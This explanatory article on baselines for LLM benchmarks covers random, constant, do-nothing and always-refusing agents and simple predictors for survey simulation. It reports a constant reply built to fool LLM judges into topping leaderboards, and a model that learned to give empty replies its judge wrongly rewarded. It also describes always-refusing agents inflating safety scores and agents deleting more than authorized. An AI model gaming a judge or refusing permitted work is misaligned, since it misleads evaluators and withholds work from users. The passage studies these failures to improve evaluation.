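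Leaderboards can show these chance levels by including a null agent. Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* tests whether simulated characters keep the same values relative to one another when the topic of conversation changes. Its "dummy" entry answers each multiple-choice question at random. The dummy's rank-order stability, the correlation between the characters' order in different conversations, is −0.009, but its combined score is 0.229 because the chance level on the other components isn't zero. Phi-3-medium has the same stability and a combined score of 0.225, and Mistral-7B has a combined score of 0.234. Without the dummy entry, readers might mistake these scores for weak but real performance. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, has a combined score of 0.836.

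An agent that gives each character an arbitrary set of answers and repeats it in every conversation is a harder test for a measure of stability than a random agent. It would have perfect rank-order stability on a repeated questionnaire, even though its answers have nothing to do with the characters. The leaderboard also checks whether related values go together as psychological theory predicts, and such an agent would probably score poorly on that part.

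## Constant replies and random actions when behaviour is judged

Many tests of a model's behaviour have no recorded human answers for comparison, so an LLM judge or a set of rules scores what the model writes or does. Null agents for such tests can give the same reply to every prompt, refuse every request, act at random or do nothing. Their scores depend on how the judge or the rules treat such behaviour, which is hard to calculate in advance, so researchers usually have to run the agents to get the scores.

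### Win rates

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's reply to that of a fixed reference model. A win rate of 50 percent means that the model is about as good as the reference, not that it performs at chance. An agent that ignores the prompts should lose almost every comparison and score close to 0.

Even for two equally good models, the expected win rate is 50 percent only if the order of the replies is random. Suppose the judge picks the first reply without reading on a share b of the prompts, and on the rest prefers the model's reply with probability w. The win rate is then

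model always first: b + (1 − b)w

model always second: (1 − b)w

random order: b/2 + (1 − b)w

If b is 0.2, a model that equals the reference (w = 0.5) scores 60 percent when it always comes first, 40 percent when it always comes second and 50 percent in random order. Even in random order, the judge's carelessness affects other scores. A useless constant reply (w = 0) scores 10 percent, and a model that is always better than the reference (w = 1) scores only 90 percent. If the judge never reads the replies, every system scores 50 percent.

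One way to test a judge is to show it the same reply twice, which it should call a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found that Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text, but picked a winner on all 40 pairs of empty replies. It also picked a winner on all 60 pairs of equally good replies with different wording, and on 58 of them it chose the same position after the replies were swapped.

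Two larger judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, never picked a winner in the main test, which used 102 pairs of identical answers. A judge that always answers "tie" would also pass this test, so Usami and colleagues tested whether the judges could recognize a better answer. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82 percent of the time with a neutral prompt and 59 percent with a stricter one, although it did equally well on the identical pairs with both prompts.

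### A constant reply at the top of the leaderboard

In October 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed that a constant reply could beat the best models on three popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, 2025). Their main results used GPT-4-1106-preview, a model from late 2023, as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto report win rates against a reference model, on 805 and 500 prompts respectively. MT-Bench has 80 prompts, and the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10.

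| Agent | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate (%) | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constant replies | 0.0–0.6 | – | – |
| Optimized constant reply | 86.5 | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified model at the time | 57.5 | 82.6 | 8.96 |

The ordinary replies were short persuasive texts unrelated to the prompts. Their scores show that the floor of AlpacaEval 2.0 with this judge is close to 0, so an honest model with a win rate of 20 percent has done much better than an agent that ignores the prompts.

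The optimized reply was also unrelated to the prompts, but Zheng and colleagues designed it to exploit a weakness in the judge. They did this without using the benchmarks' own prompts, so keeping those prompts secret would not have prevented it. The reply's score of 86.5 percent measures how far someone can mislead this judge, and it shouldn't serve as the zero point for honest models. But a high score alone can't prove that a submitted model gives good replies, so someone has to read at least a sample of them.

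The length-controlled win rate is meant to correct for judges' preference for long replies. Here the correction made the result worse, because the optimized reply was short and the correction raised its win rate above the uncorrected 76.9 percent.

Later work found that some judges accept constant replies that have not been optimized. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges that decide whether a reply is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B marked a blank reply as correct 77 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 50 percent and GPT-4o 9 percent, while Claude 4 Sonnet never did. On a second set, the rate rose to 26 percent for GPT-4o and 4 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. The score that a constant reply earns therefore has to be measured for each combination of judge and questions.

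Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a model they were training with such a judge began to produce short, empty replies, because the judge rewarded them. They then trained new judges on 20,000 additional examples of replies with no content, all labelled as wrong, which brought the error rate close to zero. Training on such examples can therefore fix this weakness, although other constant replies might still succeed.

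### Doing nothing

Rule-based scoring can be as easy to satisfy as a careless judge. τ-bench tests whether an AI agent can handle customer service requests under a company's policy, and it scores the agent mainly by whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An airline score of 60 percent becomes about 35 percent when rescaled so that doing nothing scores 0.

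In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found a more serious case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. An empty submission with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones, because the scoring rules checked the format and the agent's own report but never the data. Fixed software also carried out most of the task for the models, so a script without any language model scored 96.8 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for Kimi and Claude. After the researchers left every step to the model and checked the submitted records, scores ranged from 0 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.974 for Claude Fable 5.

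Some newer benchmarks include this check from the start. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents on everyday tasks across several online services and reports that an agent giving one fixed reply and using no tools passes none of 397 tasks.

### Always refusing

An agent that refuses everything gets the best possible score on many safety tests. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described an early example in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). It had tested its models for social bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, and some of them scored exactly 0. When a colleague who had helped build the test asked whether the models were answering the questions, Anthropic found that they weren't. An agent that answered at random would also average 0, because it would choose stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers equally often.

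The usual remedy is to add harmless requests and count how many the model fulfils. Let h be the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely and c the share of harmless ones that it fulfils. A simple combined score is

J = h + c − 1

which is Youden's J again. An agent that always refuses has h = 1 and c = 0, so it scores 0. An agent that always complies has h = 0 and c = 1, and also scores 0. So does one that refuses at random, whatever its refusal rate, because each additional refusal raises h and lowers c by the same amount on average.

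*SSP-Bench* (2026) shows why both numbers are needed. Across the models it tested, safety scores had a rank correlation of 0.836 with the rate of refusing harmless requests. Models that refused at random, each at its own rate, would show a perfect correlation, so a ranking by safety alone may largely reflect how readily models refuse. The Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98 to 99 percent but fulfilled only 78 to 84 percent of the harmless requests, which gives a J between 0.76 and 0.83. They clearly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but less well than one would infer from their safety scores alone.

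The same approach works for actions. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, reports the share of dangerous tasks in which the model carries out the dangerous action and the share of harmless tasks it doesn't complete. A robot that never moves gets a perfect 0 percent on the first measure and the worst possible 100 percent on the second. Some tasks also offer a safe way to reach the goal, so the test can distinguish models that find it from models that only decline.

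*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that counting refusals isn't enough to evaluate agents, even when the test includes harmless tasks. An agent can accept a legitimate task and still do damage by exceeding what the user authorized, for instance by deleting more files than necessary. If J is computed only from whether the agent complied, this counts as a success, so researchers also have to check what the agent did during the task.

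Refusals can also distort tests of political balance, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss any party treats all parties alike. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic's test of even-handedness also measures how often a model refuses to answer.

### Refusals in VAL-Bench

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a model takes the same position when a question is framed in opposite ways. Its about 115,000 pairs of prompts come from Wikipedia sections on controversies. One prompt might ask the model to explain why sweatshops harm workers, and the other why they are a necessary part of economic development. An LLM judge rates how well the two replies agree, from −2 for complete contradiction to 2 for complete agreement, and the benchmark converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100.

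An agent that always does as asked argues for both sides and scores 0. An agent that picks a side at random for each prompt contradicts itself half the time and scores 50. Most models tested score below 50, so they follow the framing of the prompt more consistently than a random agent would.

By definition, a pair of replies counts as complete agreement if both are refusals and as the midpoint if only one is, so an agent that always refuses should score 100. Gupta and colleagues checked the judge with four sets of replies whose correct scores they knew in advance. People also rated a sample of 50 pairs from each set.

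| Set of replies | Correct score | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, no refusals | 0 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Consistent, no refusals | 100 | 81.5 | 99 |
| One refusal in each pair | 50 | 46.5 | 51 |
| Two refusals in each pair | 100 | 92.1 | 100 |

Scoring hypothetical models is a good way to find the real ends of a scale. With this judge, a perfectly consistent model that answers every question would score about 82, while one that refuses every question would score about 92. The highest score of any real model was 68.8, so the model that always refuses would rank first by more than 20 points.

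Gupta and colleagues report refusal rates beside the scores and attribute much of the difference between models to refusals. Readers can check this from the reported figures. A pair with one refusal earns 50 points and a pair with two earns 100, so the points that refusals add to a model's score equal its refusal rate in percent. Subtracting those points from the score and dividing by the share of pairs without a refusal gives the model's average on the pairs it answered in full.

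| Model | VAL-Bench score | Refusal rate (%) | Average on pairs without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.1 | 8.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 57.4 | 1.6 | 57.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 | 6.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.1 | 24.5 |
| o4-mini | 12.0 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

The scores barely change, so refusals don't explain why the Claude models did better than GPT-4o. The comparison is imperfect because a model may refuse the questions on which it would have been least consistent, and because the judge missed some refusals.

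Empty answers could also explain some of the Claude models' lead over GPT-4o, but probably not all of it. The Claude models often replied that they had too little information, and two such replies can count as agreement. In 32 percent of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 gave at least one such reply. Even if every pair with such a reply had received the maximum score, the three Claude models would still average at least 44 on the remaining pairs, well above GPT-4o.

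Counting refusals and empty answers wouldn't detect every null agent. One that always replied "both sides have good arguments" would be perfectly consistent without refusing or claiming a lack of information. Gupta and colleagues also measure how often replies express the values that the prompts bring up, which would detect this agent because its rate would be close to zero.

### Moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. It collected about 40 million choices. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put similar dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. They reduced the choices of people and models to six shares, which record how often each spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit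 over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. If pᵢ is the human share on dimension i and mᵢ the model's, then

misalignment = √Σᵢ (mᵢ − pᵢ)²

This distance runs from 0 to √6, or 2.45. Suppose people choose one side 80 percent of the time on every dimension. An agent that flips a coin is off by 0.3 on each, so its misalignment is 0.3 × √6 = 0.73. An agent that always takes the majority side is off by 0.2 on each, so its misalignment is 0.49. Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. If people's preferences were like this, the majority agent would have scored better than at least 16 of the 19.

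As with total variation distance on yes-or-no questions, the coin-flipper does better when fewer than 75 percent of people agree, and the majority agent does better when more do. Real preferences differ between dimensions, which can change the order. If people chose one side 90 percent of the time on three dimensions and 55 percent on the other three, the coin-flipper would be at a distance of 0.70 from people and the majority agent at 0.80. Neither agent can be more than 1.22 from people, which is half the maximum, so a model in the upper half of the scale must oppose the majority on at least one dimension.

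Jin and colleagues conclude that the best models capture the nuances of human preferences, while the worst, such as GPT-4o Mini, almost always choose the same side. An agent that chose at random would also look more nuanced than GPT-4o Mini, and so would one that always spared whichever group came first. Every dilemma appears in both orders, so the second agent would spare each side exactly half the time.

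Another of their tests helps to rule out the coin-flipper. They reworded the dilemmas in five ways for two of the three best models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and at least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9 percent of cases, compared with the 37.5 percent expected from a coin-flipper. An agent that always picks the first group would agree with itself every time, so the test can't measure how much of the models' apparent balance comes from a preference for one position.

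*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) used a similar distance over nine attributes, adding whether the car swerves, whether it spares passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are obeying the law. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people and PaLM 2 was farthest. Each attribute is measured by how much it changes the chance that a group is spared. If people chose one side 80 percent of the time, the value would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a coin-flipper's would be 0. If this held for all nine attributes, the coin-flipper would be 1.8 from people. The distances in the two studies are therefore on different scales, and neither study discusses a random agent when interpreting them.

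Refusals are a further problem because Takemoto excluded replies that didn't choose a side. One version of Llama 2 gave a valid answer to about 80 percent of the dilemmas, so its distance describes only those answers. A larger version answered almost none, so it has no distance. If a model avoids particular kinds of dilemma, the remaining answers may misrepresent its preferences. The share of valid answers should therefore appear beside every distance.

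### Harm in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, builds a random agent into its scores. It consists of 134 text-based games in which a player repeatedly chooses between actions, with labels for actions that involve harm such as deception, stealing or killing. As Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe the scoring, an agent's harm is

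harm score = 100 × agent's harm / random agent's average harm

where the random agent's average comes from 1,000 playthroughs. A score of 100 therefore means as much harm as random play. Success has a separate score, the percentage of the available points that the agent earns.

Random play is a useful reference because the amount of harm an agent does depends heavily on which actions the games offer. A raw count of 20 violations is hard to interpret without knowing whether the game makes harm easy to avoid. But a score of 100, which matches random play, isn't morally neutral, because the random agent sometimes steals and kills.

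Mujtaba and colleagues tested several agents on ten of the games. One had learned by trial and error to earn as many points as possible. Another had learned in the same way but with a penalty for harmful actions, which the benchmark's creators call an artificial conscience. The new method leaves the trained agent unchanged and steers its choices during play with a classifier that predicts one kind of harm. The last column of the table adds a further null agent, which flips a weighted coin before each game and then plays either at random or as the point-seeking agent does. Its average points and violations lie on a straight line between those two agents:

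violations = 100 + 62.05 × (points − 11.98) / 17.69

| Agent | Points (%) | Violations (random = 100) | Violations of a mixed agent with about the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 155 |
| Trained for points, half steered | 15.6 | 100 | 113 |
| Fully steered by the classifier | 11.9 | 95 | 100 |
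| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 | 103 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 101 |
| Oracle that knows the harm labels | 13.1 | 82 | 104 |

Llama 2 had far fewer violations than the agent trained for points, but this is no evidence that it avoids harm, because it also earned barely more points than random play and the mixed agent matched it on both measures. The ethical prompt lowered violations slightly, but each agent played each game only ten times, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

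The second axis also changes how the two ways of reducing harm compare. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering during play outperforms the training penalty, and the half-steered agent does have slightly fewer violations. But the agent trained with a penalty kept 89 percent of the point-seeking agent's lead over random play and removed 91 percent of that agent's additional violations. The half-steered agent removed all of the additional violations but kept only 20 percent of the lead. Both did better than the mixed agent, so both methods do more than make a capable agent play badly. A practical advantage of steering is that it needs no retraining, and it can strongly reduce a chosen kind of harm. Full steering against killing, for example, reduced killing to 50 percent of the random agent's level.

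Dividing by the random agent's harm doesn't correct for the length of a game, because MACHIAVELLI adds up violations over a whole playthrough. An agent whose character dies early has fewer opportunities to do harm, so it can get a low score without avoiding any harmful actions. Reporting the number of decisions in each playthrough, or the violations per decision, would reveal this.

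## Simple predictors fitted to human data

Beating a null agent is weak evidence that a language model can stand in for survey respondents. People who need survey answers often have old survey data and standard statistical software, so their alternative to a language model is rarely an agent that ignores the question. An informed baseline uses such data to predict people's answers without a language model.

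Suppose the people who answered question A of the running example (40, 30, 20 and 10 percent) belong to two equal groups. One group's answers split 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the other's 20, 35, 30 and 15 percent. The majority null is right 40 percent of the time. A two-row table that predicts each group's most common answer is right 47.5 percent of the time. If both predict percentages instead, the table lowers the Brier loss from 0.70 to 0.645. A model with an accuracy of 44 percent would therefore beat every null agent and still do worse than the table.

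No predictor that uses only a person's group can average more than 47.5 percent accuracy. A language model given the same information can at best match the table, unless the table is based on too few people or leaves out something in the model's prompt. The table doesn't improve accuracy when both groups have the same favourite answer, as they probably would on question B.

### Six predictors and the data they need

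| Predictor | What it does | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal frequencies | gives everyone the most common answer, or the overall percentages | other people's answers to the question |
| Demographic lookup | gives the most common answer, or the percentages, in the person's group | the same, plus each person's demographics |
| Logistic regression | combines separate effects of age, education and so on | as for the lookup |
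| Nearest neighbours | averages the answers of the people with the most similar profiles | as for the lookup |
| Copula | generates artificial respondents whose answers vary together as people's do | whole questionnaires from other people |
| Question similarity | picks the answer closest in meaning to the person's earlier answers | some of the person's own answers |

Marginal frequencies predict answers in the same way as the per-item majority null or the population's percentages, but the researcher estimates the frequencies from people outside the test.

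A lookup needs a fallback for groups with very few people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* groups Americans by education, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people share all four, it falls back on education and race, and then on the marginal frequencies. Logistic regression avoids most of this problem because it estimates one effect per characteristic and doesn't need data on every combination.

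A nearest-neighbour predictor that averages its neighbours' answers can produce an answer that none of them gave. If three neighbours answer 1 and two answer 5, the average is 2.6, which rounds to 3.

A Gaussian copula works in four steps:

1. Convert each person's answer to each question into a position on a bell curve, according to its rank among all answers.
2. Measure how strongly these positions correlate for every pair of questions.
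3. Draw new sets of positions with the same correlations.
4. Convert each position back into an answer, using the observed frequencies. On question A, a draw at the 65th percentile becomes the second option and one at the 95th becomes the fourth.

The artificial respondents resemble a real sample as a whole, but a plain copula makes no prediction about any particular person.

A predictor based on question similarity needs no data from other people. It turns each possible answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that using this car would be enjoyable", and represents the sentence's meaning as a list of numbers called an embedding. It then picks the answer whose embedding is closest to that of something the person has already said. This can work because questionnaires often ask about the same thing in different words.

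### Predicting a person from demographics

*When Synthetic Users Fail* tested four models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS). Each model received a person's demographic profile, then either gave one answer or assigned a probability to every option. The researchers fitted the baselines to half of the respondents and tested all predictors on about 100 people per question from the other half. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers. When a model assigned probabilities, the option with the highest probability counted as its answer.

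| Predictor | GSS, one answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, one answer | WVS, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.563 | 0.589 | 0.236 | 0.277 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.170 | 0.269 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.569 | 0.582 | 0.249 | 0.267 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.179 | 0.182 |

No model beat the lookup on either survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, tying with it on the GSS. These figures leave out unusable replies, which inflates accuracy, especially for Llama 3.1 8B. If such replies count as wrong, its accuracy with stated probabilities falls from 0.51 to 0.22 on the GSS.

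Logistic regression scored higher still on the GSS, at 0.622. It used all seven characteristics in the models' prompts, including party identification, whereas the lookup used only four. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, used the same seven and scored 0.583, slightly below the lookup. A more complex predictor isn't always a harder baseline to beat, so fitting several is worthwhile.

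Exact-match scoring exaggerates the models' deficit on the WVS, because 11 of the 16 questions have ten-point scales and near misses count as wrong. When asked for one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 39 percent less often than the lookup, but its average error was only 6 percent larger (1.84 points against 1.74). The lookup's average error would have been smaller if it had predicted each group's median answer instead of the most common one.

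*Survey Response Generation* uses a tuned random forest as its upper bound for predicting individuals' answers, and tests it on people left out of the fitting. Its floor is the human answers in shuffled order. The study collected 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models to four surveys of voting and political attitudes in the United States and Germany.

The floor for macro-F1, the study's main metric, is about 1/K for a question with K options, however people answered. After shuffling, precision and recall for option k both equal pₖ on average, where pₖ is the share of people who chose that option, so its F1 is about pₖ, and the average of pₖ over all options is 1/K. This gives 0.33 for the American vote question with three options and 0.10 for the German one with ten. Clearing this floor is little evidence of quality, since setups that cleared it on the two German surveys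 still differed by more than 0.35 from one another. The best setups approached the random forest on some surveys, especially when the model had to choose from a fixed list of answers.

In both studies, the best models came close to a predictor fitted to demographics, so the results agree more than the studies' labels suggest. But a random forest isn't a true upper bound. On the GSS it scored 0.039 below logistic regression, so a model could outscore a forest without being exceptional. Accuracy is really limited by how much the profile reveals about the person, and some people are almost impossible to predict from their profiles. One of the hardest cases in *Survey Response Generation* was a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Donald Trump.

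### Generating a whole sample

An artificial sample can be useful even if it gets individuals wrong, as long as statistical analyses of it give the same results as analyses of real data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave 37 models 11 facts, such as age, role and sector, about each of 100 Lithuanian employees and had the models fill in a 68-item questionnaire. They compared the results with the real answers of 263 employees, including those 100.

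Their overall score weights the distributions of single answers and the correlations between items at 25 percent each. Internal consistency and the indirect effect of attitudes toward change on performance, through engagement, count for 20 percent each. Differences between demographic groups make up the remaining 10 percent.

| Source of the answers | Overall score | Correlations between items | Indirect effect |
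|---|---|---|---|
| Copula fitted to all 263 people | 0.936 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.886 | 0.923 | 0.707 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.824 | 0.805 | 0.722 |
| MiniMax-M3 (best model) | 0.814 | 0.764 | 0.998 |
| Average of the person's demographic group | 0.589 | 0.169 | 0.805 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (worst model) | 0.586 | 0.666 | 0 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.485 | 0.070 | 0.714 |
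| Marginal frequencies | 0.444 | 0.011 | 0.667 |

The first copula had access to the complete answer key, so the second is the relevant comparison. MiniMax-M3 scored about the same as the second copula, and the other 36 models scored lower.

The same data would support the opposite conclusion with a different baseline. Every model beat the marginal frequencies and the nearest neighbours, and all but one beat the group average. These three predictors do badly because they largely destroy the correlations between a person's answers. Copying one neighbour's whole questionnaire, instead of averaging five, would preserve those correlations. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė didn't test that, but a split of the human sample is a similar test. Real answers from 53 people scored 0.825 against a reference from the rest, within 0.001 of the second copula's score. A researcher who already has other people's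 questionnaires could therefore reuse them unchanged and probably do about as well as the best model.

The split also gives a second human ceiling, and which one to use depends on the claim being tested. The 100 people who scored 0.886 are part of their own reference, which raises their score. That figure suits a claim that a model reproduces those particular employees. If the claim is only that a model produces a typical sample, its score should be compared with something nearer 0.825, which MiniMax-M3 almost reaches. Overlap also raises the score of the copula fitted to 163 people, whose answers make up 62 percent of the reference.

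MiniMax-M3's score probably includes some luck. It matched the indirect effect almost perfectly, while the same people's real answers scored only 0.707 on that component, because the estimate varies a lot in a sample of 100. With 0.707 there, MiniMax-M3 would have scored 0.756 overall, and its first place among 37 models is partly due to this match. But some weightings favor the model. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave more weight to the indirect effect and group differences, MiniMax-M3 scored 0.80 and the second copula 0.70.

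Most models did poorly on tests outside the composite score. A classifier could distinguish every model's respondents from real people almost perfectly, but it could not distinguish respondents simulated by a copula fitted to the full sample. Ten of the 37 models also failed the permutation test on work engagement described earlier.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also fitted a regression to each artificial sample and used it to predict real employees' performance from their attitudes and engagement. A regression fitted to real people explained 28 percent of the variation in performance. Regressions fitted to four models' samples did at least as well, but those fitted to 20 models' samples, including that of MiniMax-M3, the model with the best overall score, did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

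### Filling in missing answers

Predicting a person's answers is easier for a model that is given some of that person's other answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* tested this with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small on two surveys, one of 500 people about automated cars and one of 426 people about light electric vehicles. The models received about 20, 50 or 80 percent of each person's answers and predicted the rest. The baselines used question similarity, with two kinds of embedding.

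On the car survey, all three models beat both baselines at every percentage of known answers. On the light-vehicle survey, Gemini 3.7 Flash beat them with 50 and 80 percent of answers known, and GPT-5.6 Luna only with 50 percent. No model had a clear lead with 20 percent. The paper claims in its discussion that all the models led everywhere except on the light-vehicle survey with 20 percent known, but its significance tests don't support this.

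The language models' lead over the baseline depends on how well the researcher tunes the baseline. On the car survey, with half of the answers known, a baseline that used only the single most similar earlier answer had a weighted kappa of 0.34 with an older embedding (SBERT) and 0.41 with a newer one (from Gemini). SBERT reached 0.42 when the baseline combined the votes of the 11 most similar answers. The study kept the single-answer version, despite its lower score, because it better preserved the relationships between questions. In a separate check with half the answers known, the language models scored between 0.54 and 0.62, so their lead in that setting was too large for tuning to explain.

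The models were weaker at reproducing how answers vary together. On the light-vehicle survey with 20 percent of answers known, the similarity between the completed and real data on this measure was 0.95 for the Gemini embedding and 0.87 to 0.91 for the models. With 80 percent known, every method scored at least 0.98, but a high score is easy to reach in that case because most of the completed data consists of real answers.

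The car data are public and the light-vehicle data aren't, so the models may have been trained on the car data. The paper also suggests that automated cars are a more familiar topic. The lead could also arise because the models can predict which statements people generally agree with, which is enough to raise a pooled kappa. Marginal frequencies would show how much of the lead comes from this, but the study didn't include them.

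### Is the comparison unfair?

A natural objection is that a lookup or copula uses thousands of answers to the test questions, while the language model gets none. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the baselines had answers from roughly 4,300 people per GSS question and 44,600 per WVS question.

Whether it is unfair to compare a model with a lookup fitted to human data depends on what data the user has. A company with last year's customer survey can fit a lookup in minutes, so it has good reason to demand that a model do better. A researcher with a new question and no respondents can't fit one, so a model that scores below the lookup could still be useful to them.

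Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė offer two replies to the objection. First, they gave a copula the same profile facts as the models. Its score barely changed: it got 0.929 when tested on people outside the fitting sample, compared with 0.936 for the plain copula fitted to everyone. The new copula still had an advantage over the models, because it had human answers as well as the profiles, but the result suggests that the profiles contain little that could improve this particular score.

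Second, they put three real people's completed questionnaires into the prompts of six models. The average score went from 0.664 to 0.658. This comes closer to addressing the objection, and it shows that a few examples weren't enough to fix the models' answers. But fine-tuning on the larger set of 163 questionnaires might have worked better.

A more useful reply is to measure how much data the model is worth. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, define a model's equivalent sample size as

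N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(model)

where e(N) is the average error of a chosen statistical method after training on N people. To estimate e(N), they divide the data into blocks of N people, train the method on one block at a time and test it on everyone else.

They applied this to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. Open-weight language models, given written profiles of individuals, predicted hourly wages about as well as the statistical method trained on data from about 20 people, and home ownership about as well as the method trained on data from about 600. A researcher with data from 100 people would therefore do better to train the statistical method for wages but use the language model for home ownership.

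N* depends on the chosen method. A weak method needs more data to match the language model, which makes the model look more valuable, and if the method never matches it, N* is infinite. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend methods that suit the task. Bang and colleagues use a different measure, which expresses a model's worth as a number of respondents, based on how well it estimates a population's percentages rather than how well it predicts individuals.

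### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the data available to the baseline. Models generally outperformed the baseline in *LLMs as survey respondents*, where it had the same information about each person as the models did and no data from anyone else. Models matched the baseline or did worse when it could use other people's answers to the same questions.

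Group and individual predictions also give different impressions of the same model. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the GSS percentages was 0.011, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper reports no baseline for this result, but a small survey provides one. With K options and n randomly chosen people, the expected divergence is roughly

0.18 (K − 1) / n

For these ten questions, a divergence of 0.011 is about what one would get by asking 28 people. That accuracy could be valuable to someone with no data, but 28 people is a small sample for a survey that normally has thousands of respondents.

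The studies disagree more directly about whether models exaggerate demographic differences. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in a model's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one fact in each profile and found no general exaggeration. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 among real people.

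The choice of measure could explain part of this. For two equal groups whose averages differ by d, with a standard deviation of w within each group, the share of variation explained is

(d²/4) / (d²/4 + w²)

With d = 0.46 and w = 1, group membership explains 5 percent of the variance. If a model reproduces the difference exactly but halves the standard deviation within groups, the share rises to 17 percent. The models in the Lithuanian study had roughly half the human standard deviation on many items. A rise from 1.5 to 67 percent is probably too large to come from reduced variation alone, so models may actually exaggerate the effect of political views, which the Lithuanian profiles didn't include.

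Models predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. In the Lithuanian study, the indirect effect was positive for 36 of 37 models, but the models' median was 0.42, compared with 0.16 among people. Predicting no effect would have been closer to the human value than at least half of the models were. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) similarly recommends using models to explore ideas and human data to estimate effect sizes.

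The age of the models explains less. *Survey Response Generation* used open models from 2024 and 2025, and two of the four in *When Synthetic Users Fail* are Llama models from 2024. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, which did much better than the open models at predicting group percentages in the tests by Bang and colleagues. Newer models may therefore better predict the answers of groups and of people whose other answers are known. They have less room to improve on predictions from demographics alone, because a better model can't extract information that a profile doesn't contain. In the Lithuanian study, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.7, scoring 0.74 against 0.79.

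### Matching the baseline to the claim

The right baseline is the best simple method that the model's users could apply with the data they would have. It should be given the same facts about each person as the model and tested on people whose answers were not used to fit it.

| Claim about the model | Baseline it should beat |
|---|---|
| It predicts individuals from their demographics | Logistic regression and a lookup, fitted to other people's answers |
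| It fills in a person's missing answers | A regression on the person's known answers, fitted to other people; question similarity if nobody has answered the new question |
| It produces a sample fit for statistical analysis | A copula, or whole questionnaires copied from other people |
| It estimates a group's percentages | The group's last survey, the whole population's percentages, or a small new sample |
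| It estimates the effect of a treatment or message | The average effect in similar past experiments, or no effect |
| It answers questions for which no human data exist | The average answer to similar questions |

A researcher can test the last claim by hiding the human answers to some questions and fitting the baseline only to the answers to the rest. When users will have some data but nobody knows how much, an equivalent sample size is more informative than a single win or loss, because each user can compare it with the number of people they could afford to survey.

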